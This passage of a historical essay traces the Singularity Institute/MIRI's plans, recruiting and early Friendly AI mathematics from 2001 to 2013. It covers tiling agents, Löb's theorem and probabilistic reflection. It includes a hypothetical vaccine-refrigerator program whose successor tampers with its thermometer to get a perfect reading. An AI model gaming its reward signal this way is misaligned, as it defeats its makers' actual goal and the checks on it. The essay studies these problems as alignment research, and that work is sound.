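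Yudkowsky had used the same range himself, and he once explained how he chose it. His real guess for the Singularity was about 2008 to 2015, and he widened it at both ends until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. The range expressed his uncertainty informally, and he did not calculate it from the number of programmers or the amount of code.

In 2001, the likely dates were seven to nine years away. The most common forecasts in the collection that Armstrong and colleagues studied were 15 to 25 years away, so the Institute was considerably more optimistic than most. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the forecast to argue that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The Institute published the forecast in its own name, but Yudkowsky was its researcher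 and had given the same range, so it is fair to hold him partly responsible. The forecast is harder to refute because it depended on funding that did not come, but the Institute should have said how much money it needed.

### Flare, 2001 to 2003

Flare was the only part of the January 2000 plan that the Institute tried to build. On 12 July 2001, Yudkowsky explained why the AI itself could not be open source, but added that the Institute planned to develop at least one of its tools that way. The Institute launched the Flare project under Dmitriy Myshkin on 23 July. According to Timelines Wiki, it secured the domain name flare.org that December.

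The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes a statement of Flare's goals that presented "annotative programming" as the next step in the development of programming. Programmers first wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. They later learned to organise programs as procedures, and then as objects that combine data with the operations on them. Flare's developers expected it to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. They also thought that people who learned to read Flare would program differently afterwards, whether or not they ever used it.

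The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003. Timelines Wiki mentions technical challenges and changing priorities but gives no details. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had guessed that, once someone else was leading the work, Flare would need one or two years to become stable enough for AI programming. Two years from the July 2001 launch was July 2003, so the Institute cancelled Flare at about the end of the period he had guessed.

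Flare's cancellation is weak evidence about seed AI, since a new programming language can fail for many ordinary reasons and the private team could use an existing one. It is better evidence about the Institute's ability to carry out a project, because Flare, the part of the plan Yudkowsky had meant to hand over, was still cancelled after two years.

### The 2003 hiring page

By 2003 the Institute was looking for people to build the AI. According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky wrote in an update that April that it needed bright programmers, and he was planning a book about rationality to attract talented people. He described the programmers' job on a web page, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, which *Yudkowsky and MIRI* quotes at length.

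The page distinguished the central work on the AI from tasks that a programmer could do separately from the "deep AI issues". The separate tasks suited what Yudkowsky called a "True Hacker", an older term for an exceptionally able and devoted programmer. They correspond to the isolated jobs he had been willing to give loosely associated programmers in 2001. He now described the posts as "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", evidently expecting everyone else on the team to be a genius, and warned that competition for the slots would be very tight.

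Even for these lesser posts, he wanted programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output". Some knowledge of cognitive science would help. He said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", although he would not exclude people who had one. The team would probably work in Java, a widely used commercial language, so he no longer expected to need a specially invented one. He later recalled that he was then imagining a large body of code that programmers would start writing within a few years.

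The page, as *Yudkowsky and MIRI* quotes it, sets a hiring target for the quality of the people but not their number. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of positions for non-geniuses would depend on how many separate tasks there turned out to be. He could not know that until somebody had divided up the design, and two years earlier he had argued that most of a mind could not be divided that way.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He said the people he would eventually hire did not need to read all of it, because a hint would be enough for them. If a single careless programmer can ruin an AI that cannot be corrected later, it is reasonable to leave a post empty rather than hire the wrong person. But the approach works only if the right people keep applying while the others give up, and able people often underestimate themselves.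 Some readers who could have helped the Institute said later that the page had discouraged them from contacting it. Yudkowsky had meant it only for the programming team, not for everyone who might want to work there.

The page also damaged his reputation among AI researchers. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* describes a machine-learning researcher who thought it was clearly the work of a crank, and the blogger had at first taken it for a parody. The job advertisement's dismissive remark about doctorates matters more than its tone, which has no bearing on how many people a seed AI needs. The remark risked driving away people who had seen AI projects fail firsthand and might have noticed what was missing from the design.

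### The Institute in May 2004

The first issue of *The SIAI Voice* carried a progress report on "an upcoming software development project". The aim was still to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, in the form of a Friendly seed AI. The programmers would use an architecture that the Institute had developed from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and considered much more comprehensive and sophisticated than the original. The Institute announced in May 2004 that this framework was "close to completion", but did not name a document in which outsiders could examine the improved version.

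The theory of Friendliness was less advanced, and the Institute admitted that it needed "a great deal of work". Yudkowsky later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had looked back critically at his old AI proposals in late 2002. The bulletin set out a policy of not starting any project that might threaten humanity's survival until someone had proved that the overall result would be good for all humanity. In 2001 he had hoped that a sound architecture would let the AI correct its makers' mistakes. Under the new policy, much more of the theory had to come before the programming, which affected the whole schedule.

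The bulletin left unclear whether the remaining work would take one more year or several decades, because it set two different standards. One was a proof that an AI would benefit everyone, an extraordinary requirement when nobody had proved anything similar about even a simple program running in the real world. But the Institute also wrote that it would develop the theory until it was "complete enough to allow project initiation", which might be a much easier standard to meet.

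The Institute nevertheless believed it was close enough to start forming the development team. It had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and was "actively searching" for others with experience in software engineering and cognitive science. Suitable volunteers might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time. The Institute called this group the "core team" but did not say how many people it wanted.

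More than three years had passed since Yudkowsky gave Atkins his list of steps. The Institute had completed the first step in April 2001, when it obtained tax-exempt status. It had not completed the second, because the design was not ready for engineers to build. It had found one confirmed colleague for Yudkowsky and was still looking for money to support Yudkowsky himself.

In the same bulletin, the Institute asked for that money. It wanted major donors to pledge up to $10,000 to match other gifts during a 90-day appeal. A fully successful appeal would raise $20,000, all of it towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky so that he could continue working on the theory. Jason Joachim had made the first pledge, of $2,000. Apart from regular donations of $280 a month, the Institute listed $8,600 in gifts for March and April, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans.

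These sums show how little of its plan the Institute could carry out, though not what a seed AI would cost. In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought two developers could start work with about $30,000 and hope for grants. The 2004 appeal would raise at most two-thirds of that amount, for one researcher who was not yet ready to start programming.

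## The search for a few exceptional mathematicians, 2005 to 2012

In May 2004 the Institute was looking for people with software engineering experience. By late 2009 Yudkowsky was telling potential recruits that "AI is not a coding problem", and that mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, would help get his attention. He was commenting on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), where readers were complaining about the old hiring page and its plan to use Java. He still expected to need some complicated, fast algorithms, but he suspected that most of what people had to put into the AI would not be low-level code. He saw getting an AI to prove things about its own program as a separate problem.

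The Institute as a whole changed more slowly. In July 2008 it helped to found OpenCog, an AI programming project under Ben Goertzel, then the Institute's director of research. According to Timelines Wiki, eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer with money from Google, and the project stayed central to Goertzel's work at the Institute until 2010. For a year or two, the Institute was supporting a large coding project while its main theorist thought that code was the lesser part of the problem.

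The Singularity Institute was already seeking volunteers with other skills. Early in 2009, the *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered work on academic papers about AI risk and on lessons in rational thinking. In May 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* listed "a tendency to win math competitions" among the desired qualities.

### The case for a few rare people

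Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 that the makers of a self-improving AI might not get a second attempt, and the Institute's later leaders agreed. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) said, "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out." An intelligence explosion is the rapid self-improvement that the Institute expected of a seed AI. Programmers usually find their mistakes by running the program. If nobody can safely do that with a seed AI, its designers have to establish beforehand, by argument, that it will behave well, and mathematical proof is the most reliable kind of argument people have.

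The Institute also believed that a nearly correct answer would be useless. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), it listed precision among its values and explained that the most important problems have one exactly correct answer among many that look possible. A large staff can improve a rough answer by working on it longer, but not if the answer is wrong from the start and nobody can tell.

The mathematics needed for Friendly AI did not exist. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser (2012) expected the team to "create lots of new math" as it worked. In the terms Armstrong and colleagues later used, this is insight rather than grind, and adding people speeds up an insight only if one of them can have it. On this view, a project that lacks the central ideas should prefer one person who might find them to fifty competent programmers.

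Secrecy was another reason to keep the group small. Muehlhauser thought that most of the team's work would concern AI architecture and that careless outsiders could use it to build something dangerous. Each new member might take that knowledge elsewhere.

The Institute's finances gave the argument some support. Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published notes on an interview in which Jasen Murray and others from the Institute said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They had some ideas that more money would help with, but they were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project. If the Institute, with half a million dollars a year, didn't know how to spend more on its central problem, money was probably not its main constraint.

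These considerations are good reasons to seek people of unusual ability, but they don't show how many such people the problem needs or how long they would take. They also depend on the missing ideas being mathematical, which nobody could know before finding them. Critics later disputed the reliance on such a small elite.

### How a program could trust its successor

One question for these mathematicians was how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own code "while holding a constant overall goal", in the words of Karnofsky's notes. Suppose a program controls a refrigerator with the goal of keeping the vaccines inside between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. It has written a new version of itself that is faster and better at planning. Before handing over control, it needs to verify that the new version has the same goal.

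It could begin by testing the new version on old records. Perhaps the two versions agree in all of 10,000 past situations. But the new version may be aiming for the right thermometer reading instead of the right temperature. The reading matched the temperature in every record, so the test could not reveal the difference. The difference appears when the new version discovers that it can get a perfect reading by tampering with the thermometer.

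The old program also can't rely on working out everything the new one will do, because the new version is supposed to find plans that the old one would miss. If the old program could predict all of those plans in time to use them, there would be no reason to build a successor.

A proof might avoid both problems. The old program does not have to predict which actions its successor will choose if it can prove a general statement about them, such as that the successor acts only after proving that the action will keep the vaccines in range. The old program must then also accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both versions reason by the same rules, this means accepting that its own rules prove only true statements. This is hard to do in formal logic, and the Institute researched the problem in 2012 and 2013. The successor will face the same problem when it writes a third version.

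Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of spoiling the goal, the goal survives *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the number of modifications in MIRI's own illustration, that probability is only about 37%. To raise it to 99%, *p* would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. These values of *p* are only illustrative, but they show why the Institute wanted something stronger than testing.

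Muehlhauser listed several related questions in 2011. One was how to give an AI preferences about the outside world rather than a reward signal, which is the thermometer problem. Another was how an AI can keep its goal when it changes its ideas about what the world is made of. If the refrigerator program replaced its notion of temperature with a theory of moving molecules, it would have to work out what "8 degrees" referred to in the new theory. He also wanted to extend Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer program could express, and then to find versions of such ideal methods that a real computer could run.

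A LessWrong user, XiXiDu, asked what the Institute would do if someone as capable as Terence Tao offered to work on Friendly AI full-time and for free. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Muehlhauser replied that Tao was "exactly the kind of person we need" and offered him the questions above. But he said the Institute would first like to explain the problems in full technical detail, and was short of the researchers and money to do so.

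He also estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". He said the thinking was finished and the Institute needed people to write it up. That takes skill, but far more people can do it than can do what Tao does. A brilliant mathematician who joined in December 2011 would have had some interesting questions to work on but very little written research to read. By the director's account, then, the Institute's most immediate shortage that month was of fairly ordinary researchers.

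### Writing about rationality

Yudkowsky first tried to find such people by writing about how to think. He had mentioned a book for this purpose in April 2003, and that year he also published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, an introduction to the mathematics of changing beliefs in response to evidence. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky became a contributor. He founded LessWrong, a community blog, in February 2009, and that April he finished the Sequences, a long series of essays.

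The connection with AI is not obvious, and Muehlhauser was asked about it. He said that people who think about an intelligence explosion have to overcome their biases and make the right predictions before they can run any experiments. They also have to get past common false beliefs before they can see the problem. The essays were meant to attract people who could do this and to make them better at it.

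LessWrong began with a temporary ban on discussing AI, which was to last until after April 2009. The Institute's call for volunteers that spring needed an exemption. The ban suited a strategy of teaching people to reason before bringing up the unusual conclusions, though it was an odd rule for a site that would recruit AI researchers.

The plan worked very well for gathering an audience. In August 2011 the Institute claimed that LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places. The plan also helped with fundraising. Yudkowsky had begun the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in February 2010, and Muehlhauser thought it brought in perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money from the summer 2011 appeal. According to Timelines Wiki, later surveys found that at least four major donors of 2013 had first come across the Institute through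 the story.

The number of researchers is much less clear. Timelines Wiki credits LessWrong with introducing many of the visiting fellows to the Institute but gives no count. Muehlhauser said that a "subset" of the community was contributing to work on AI and that the Harry Potter story had brought in "several valuable new people", but those phrases don't show how many people became researchers.

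His best example was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Yudkowsky had described some open problems on the blog, readers had proposed solutions and improved them, and a workshop and a mailing list had followed. Muehlhauser compared this to the Polymath Project, which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers started on his blog in 2009. Gowers invited anyone to help with a hard unsolved problem. After 37 days and 800 comments from 27 people, he was confident they had solved it.

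The comparison with Polymath does not fit easily with a search for a tiny elite. The project's contributors included a high-school teacher, and they did not share a workplace or employer. But Gowers and Tao, both Fields Medalists, also contributed, so its success does not show that the others could have succeeded without them.

The writing also took up the time of Yudkowsky, whom the Institute relied on most for its theory. In February 2011 he was working on two books about rationality. That August the Institute planned for him to finish them and "return to Friendly AI research", and in December he was still spending only some of his time on AI. So for several years, he and the Institute acted as though finding more people was more valuable than his own research. This implies an estimate of the effort required, consistent with a belief that the problem was too large for Yudkowsky and his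 few colleagues and that there was still enough time to find others.

### The Visiting Fellows programme

In June 2009, the Institute began inviting volunteers to live and work with its staff. Fifteen people came to a large house in Santa Clara, California, that summer. Later volunteers stayed for one week to three months, and the Institute paid for their flights, food and lodging.

In her call for fellows in late 2009, Anna Salamon asked for people who were capable, tried seriously to be rational and cared about reducing the risk of human extinction. She treated brilliance at mathematics or philosophy as a bonus, along with experience in management, web design and law. She also told hesitant readers to apply and "let us be the one to say 'no'", which was the opposite of Yudkowsky's earlier policy of scaring people away. In the comments, she said that nineteen people had emailed her so far.

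The fellows did much besides mathematics. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday there in 2009, working on papers, the Singularity Summit website, and The Uncertain Future, a site where visitors could combine their own probabilities for future events. The developer then looked for a programming job in the area, partly to earn money to donate, which was useful to the Institute but did not add a mathematician. By early 2011 the fellows' work had moved closer to the central problem, and they were trying to model friendliness and formalise a version of decision theory. Some were also considering why astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations.

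By then the programme cost about $15,000 a month. At that rate it would cost $180,000 a year, over a third of the Institute's total spending of roughly $500,000. Murray, who ran the programme, told Karnofsky that it had "almost paid for itself" through donations. He expected it to end in its existing form in March 2011, and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow in June.

None of these accounts gives the total number of fellows who became researchers. Muehlhauser's case is the best documented. He had assumed he was not special enough even for an unpaid place, until Louie Helm, a volunteer who later joined the staff, persuaded him to apply. Within nine months of first contacting the Institute, he had gone from intern to researcher to executive director. The last promotion took him out of research, and he admitted that the research team "took a hit" as a result. Carl Shulman became a paid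 researcher at about the same time as Muehlhauser, after much volunteer work that included several papers.

### Outreach to young mathematicians

In the Strategic Plan, the Institute proposed to look for researchers in universities, at Mathematical Olympiad events and at TopCoder programming competitions. If it could raise enough money, it would hold a two-week summer programme for students who had qualified for the American Olympiad training camps or finished in the top 50 of the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. Students would learn some decision theory and try doing research. The Institute hoped the programme might "even discover motivated talent" for its team.

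Readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* argued about whether contests find the right people. One asked why the Institute did not look at past achievements in original research instead. Another answered that most students have not had a chance to do any, and that those who have may have had an adviser choose the problem and guide them through it. Paul Christiano, a research associate of the Institute and an Olympiad silver medallist, evidently joined in too, writing that contests miss many able people but produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. By then he and others had used contest results to choose students for SPARC, a summer programme that included lessons in rationality.

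However, someone who had taught mathematics to high-school students warned in 2010, under the call for fellows, that contest winners often attempt only problems they feel sure they can solve. If this habit is common, it is a serious drawback to recruiting them for this work, because nobody knew whether the Institute's problems had solutions. Everyone in these exchanges argued from personal experience, and the Institute had no record of how its contest winners performed as researchers.

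The same discussion contains the closest thing to a timetable. A critic said that people whose latest achievement is a school contest would need at least five to ten years to learn enough for basic research. Someone who seems to have been sympathetic to the Institute's plan replied "Yes. So?", because those years could be used to interest them in rationality and the risks of AI. By this estimate, a student who was 18 in 2012 would have been ready to start in 2017 at the earliest. The Institute did not adopt this figure, but its recruiting made sense only if it had that much time.

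### What the Institute said about money and numbers in 2011

The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that the project itself "could cost several million dollars per year" once they had the right groundwork and the right team. That was several times the Institute's whole budget, but far below the hundred million to a billion dollars at the top of Yudkowsky's scale in January 2000. They did not say how many people this would pay for or how many years the project would take. It was a rough budget for a future project, and the Institute was not asking for the money yet.

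The Strategic Plan came out six months later. Muehlhauser, who was then an intern, had spent over a hundred hours on it with the rest of the staff, and the board approved it, so its targets are the Institute's own. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the notice that announced it on 26 August, described it as a statement of near-term goals. The Institute planned for two levels of funding:

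| Funding | Targets for research staff | Other plans for research |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Four to eight more research associates | Yudkowsky's return to Friendly AI |
| $500,000 more, then steady | The same, plus two full-time researchers | The two-week summer programme, large prizes for solving problems, visiting professors and workshops |

These are hiring targets based on what the Institute could afford. The first of its three strategies was to "solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory", and the first task under it was to clarify what those problems were. The Institute gave no date for solving them, and one would have been worth very little at that stage. It also did not include a Friendly AI team among its top priorities for 2011 and 2012, which were research publications, outreach and fundraising, better management, and the Singularity Summit.

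In the December question session, XiXiDu asked whether 10 or 100 million dollars would make a difference. Muehlhauser said that deciding how to spend 100 million would be a big project in itself, but he bet that the Institute would argue its case personally to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers. It would pay those it convinced to work together in one building, and hire several administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Muehlhauser did not say how many people he expected to hire or how long they would need.

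Another questioner, quartz, wanted to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years. Muehlhauser agreed that this would require more research, but he did not predict that the textbook would appear by then. Such a textbook would be an early product of the field, well short of a finished AI. He held a second session in January 2012. Timelines Wiki's summary of the two sessions mentions the difficulty of attracting top researchers and the lack of milestones for measuring progress.

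### The Friendly AI team

Muehlhauser described the people he wanted most fully in 2012, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. The team would be a group of researchers at the Institute who worked on the whole problem of making a Friendly AI. He called its future members "superhero mathematicians" and gave six main requirements:

- very high intelligence and mathematical ability, probably at the level of an Olympiad medallist
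- trustworthiness, because the work could be dangerous in the wrong hands
- altruism, because humanity's fate might depend on them
- determination and a capacity for hard work
- a deep commitment to reducing the risk from AI, so that a hedge fund or Google could not hire them away
- unusual rationality, partly to avoid philosophical confusion

He concluded that the number of people on Earth who met all six requirements "may be very close to 0". A rough calculation shows how the number could be that low. One reader put the number of Olympiad medallists at fewer than 500 a year, which would give at most 10,000 over twenty years. If each of the other five qualities is found in one in ten medallists, independently of the rest, the expected number of qualified people is 10,000 × (1/10)⁵, or 0.1. The one-in-ten rates are invented, and the real qualities probably overlap. The pool was also larger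 than this, because Muehlhauser meant anyone with a medallist's ability, whether or not they had entered the contest, though a few more requirements of the same kind would offset the difference.

If such people hardly existed, the Institute would have to create them. Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was the hardest of the qualities to change, so his "very rough" strategy started with that:

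1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Teach them about AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those, with some further training if it helps.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

The three-month trial is the only length of time in this strategy, and "few" is the only indication of the team's size. Muehlhauser wrote that all the steps would cost money but did not name a sum. He set a standard for each person but did not say how many people it would take to solve the problem, or how long they would need. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed at a couple of dozen staff in January 2000.

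Muehlhauser was also unsure that the Institute should have such a team, and wrote that the question needed more research and debate. He argued that the preparations would be valuable anyway, because they would make the Institute a better organisation and bring very able people into work on AI risk, whatever they ended up doing. Much of his list of next steps therefore covered administration, including a professional bookkeeper, a clearer website and an endowment to pay the core researchers.

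This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, and far more cautious than the Institute's plans of 2000 to 2004. It also makes the post very hard to test as an estimate, because the preparations could count as a success even if the team never formed, or formed and failed.

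## Open-ended mathematical research, 2012 to 2013

From 11 to 18 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, met to work on logic and probability. By the end of the week they had the core of a new mathematical result. MIRI later counted the meeting as its first research workshop. The Institute was still far from having a Friendly AI team, but it had found that it could make progress with people who had other jobs.

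### The change of strategy

In April 2013 the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and make the mathematics of Friendly AI its research priority (MIRI 2013). Its staff had spent dozens of hours on strategy between January and March and taken advice from more than twenty outsiders. Karnofsky had published a long critique of the Institute the year before. MIRI had already sold the Singularity Summit, which it still helped to produce, and given up its rationality training. It had chosen a general name because researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

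MIRI thought others could now do much of the outreach. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were speaking publicly about AI risk, and both had more prestige than MIRI. Strategy research, such as forecasting how AI will develop, was hard to pay for because very few people knew enough to do it. It also rested on assumptions that many academics did not share.

Mathematical research had an advantage in attracting able people, because a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without believing that humanity's future depends on it. The Institute had spent years trying to persuade such people that its problem was important, and now some were working through its proofs without having been persuaded. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of one result, Tim Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it.

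### The workshops

MIRI planned several more workshops in 2013, with four to eight participants and a cost of about $5,000 each. It said that it might hire mathematicians but might not, because it first wanted to find out cheaply how to produce this kind of research. Muehlhauser gave the attendance in the part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that deals with Friendly AI research:

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Main subjects |
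|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 1 week | 4 | Logic, probability and self-reference |
| April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible |
| July 2013 | 1 week | 8 | Agents that reason about themselves; reasoning without knowing every consequence of one's beliefs |
| September 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013, in Oxford | 1 week | 11 | The same as July |
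| December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | The same as July |

The five workshops of 2013 took between 58 and 79 person-weeks, assuming everyone at the shorter ones stayed for the whole week. That is at most about a year and a half of work by one researcher, and some of that time was spent on tutorials.

Thirty-five different researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and three held university faculty posts. Almost all were under thirty and had published little, and Muehlhauser wanted to attract more experienced people. They were far from the "superhero mathematicians" of his 2012 post, but working for a week on a problem in logic takes mathematical ability and does not require lifelong devotion to reducing the risk from AI.

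Outsiders could apply from June, and 227 people had sent serious applications by the end of the year. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with the staff. One participant, Nate Soares, had prepared by studying textbooks from a list of recommended courses on MIRI's website. MIRI also used the workshops to try out potential employees, and expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014.

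The December workshop led to seven technical reports. Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years, counting his unpublished work. Outsiders can't check that claim, and even Muehlhauser's comparison of the public work was subjective. In its part on operations, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) states that the organisation had not found numerical measures that tracked what it cared about.

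He was disappointed that the workshops had not led to more independent research. He found that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and still produce nothing useful to it. This slightly weakens the argument for mathematics, because a clear problem attracts people who don't share MIRI's purpose, while those who did share it had contributed by far the most.

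### The Löbian obstacle

The refrigerator program from the previous section illustrates what the mathematicians were working on. Suppose the old program is to hand over control to a faster version of itself. Both versions reason in the same formal system, T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for basic arithmetic. Each version takes an action only after proving in T that the action will keep the vaccines between 2 and 8 degrees.

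Switching on the new version is itself an action, so the old program has to prove that it is safe. It might reason like this:

1. I have read the new version's code, and I can prove that it will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So every action of the new version will be safe, and I may switch it on.

The old program can't prove step 2 in T, although the step seems too obvious to need an argument. This is because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

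Suppose T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The old program can't avoid step 2 by checking each future action itself, because it cannot foresee all its successor's plans. Giving it a stronger system allows only a limited number of rewrites. Call the original system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A program that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀. T₂ can be built from T₁ in the same way, and so on, but each program can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. A program that starts in T₁₀ can therefore rewrite itself ten times, and the last version cannot approve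 any successor like itself. The Institute wanted a program that could keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but under this scheme every improved version has to use a weaker system than the one before.

### What the tiling paper solved

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called agents "tiling" if they approve building very similar agents, because the pattern then repeats like tiles on a floor. They had refined the work with Christiano and Bárász in November 2012 and again at the April workshop.

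Their draft shows that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle. One of these, which MIRI called the "infinite waterfall", replaces the ladder with an endless descending series of systems, each able to verify the next, so a program can keep approving successors indefinitely. The program still never trusts a system exactly like its own. According to the paper's abstract, the methods only partially address the underlying puzzles about rational agents.

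Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their method to worlds that the agent knows only partly but that contain no chance events, and had only a "very crude" extension to worlds with chance events. New evidence can change a probability but doesn't invalidate a proof, so the parent may give a plan a high probability of success while its successor, which has seen more, gives it a low one. Nobody knew what rule a self-modifying agent should use to approve a successor whose judgements might differ from its own in this way.

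Limited computing power raised another difficulty. An agent can't insist on the best possible action if it has no time to compare them all, and a rule that accepts anything good enough is too weak. The paper did not even partly solve this problem. In June 2013 there was therefore only a partial account of how an idealised agent, reasoning with certainty, could trust its successor. A working refrigerator program would have a faulty thermometer and limited memory, so it would also have to deal with uncertainty and limited computing power.

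Yudkowsky defended the idealised problem by comparing it with chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible game. Describing that program is very far from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but someone who can't describe it is confused about what playing chess involves. He thought the same was true of self-modification, but admitted that nobody could be certain of it.

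In the discussion of the draft, Jonah Sinick, who had worked for GiveWell, doubted that the model would resemble any AI people actually built. He thought there might be billions of equally plausible models, and that it would be better to wait until the right one was clearer. Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one design to another, and that by Sinick's reasoning no AI research of the previous sixty years could have been useful. Yudkowsky was right about research in general, but he didn't show that this particular idea would carry over.

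There was also disagreement about the need for proof. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be able to modify itself a billion times without each change adding its own significant risk of disaster. Sinick pointed out that the risks need not be equal. If the first change has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2%. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, suggested that statistical methods could also link the risks, so that they would not simply add up. Neither explained how to build an AI with these properties, but they showed that proof was only one possible answer, so it might be possible to build a Friendly AI without overcoming the Löbian obstacle.

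### Truth and probability

The November 2012 result takes a different approach to self-trust. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own definition of truth. If it did, one could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász replaced truth with probability. As MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains, a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own "subjective probability" function, P. They asked that P should know its own values to within any margin of error. If the probability of a statement φ really lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then P should be certain that it does:

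*a* < P(φ) < *b* implies P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

A version of Tarski's sentence shows why this is possible. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half". If P(G) were 0.4, the system would assign probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.39 and 0.41, and therefore probability 1 to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were 0.6, the same reasoning would give G probability 0, which is also a contradiction. The only value left is exactly 0.5. The system can then place P(G) within any chosen distance of 0.5, but it cannot determine whether P(G) is slightly below 0.5, so it gives G even odds.

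The four authors proved that a consistent P of this kind exists for the whole language. Their proof gives no method for calculating P, and no real program could use it as it stands. The result mattered mainly because it suggested that the old limits on self-reference might be less severe for a mind that reasons with probabilities. Muehlhauser called this line of work one possible path to solving the tiling problem. Twelve years later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, were still sketching basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

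### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Muehlhauser's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, published on MIRI's blog in November 2013, described the kind of progress he hoped for. It begins with the question of how people can learn what causes what. Philosophers worked on this question for centuries and slowly made ideas such as probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds.

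Muehlhauser thought that each part of Friendly AI was at some stage of moving from philosophy to mathematics. The goal of making an AI benevolent and open to moral progress was still philosophical, as was the question of what people would want if they knew more, which the April strategy statement called too confusing to state crisply. The Löbian obstacle had reached the mathematical stage, though only for toy versions of the problem.

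Research on cooperation had progressed further. Douglas Hofstadter had argued that two rational players who know they think alike should cooperate, even when each could gain by betraying the other. Patrick LaVictoire and others at the workshops helped turn this idea into mathematics by studying programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, which also stops a program from approving its successor, implies that both find the proof and cooperate rather than wait for each other forever.

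Muehlhauser wrote that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that some very able thinkers had wrongly believed completely solved the problem of learning from experience. The method does not, for example, treat the predictor as part of the world it predicts, a gap that MIRI was studying. He warned that an error like this could be fatal in the first self-improving AI, and he borrowed Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline" for the work of avoiding it.

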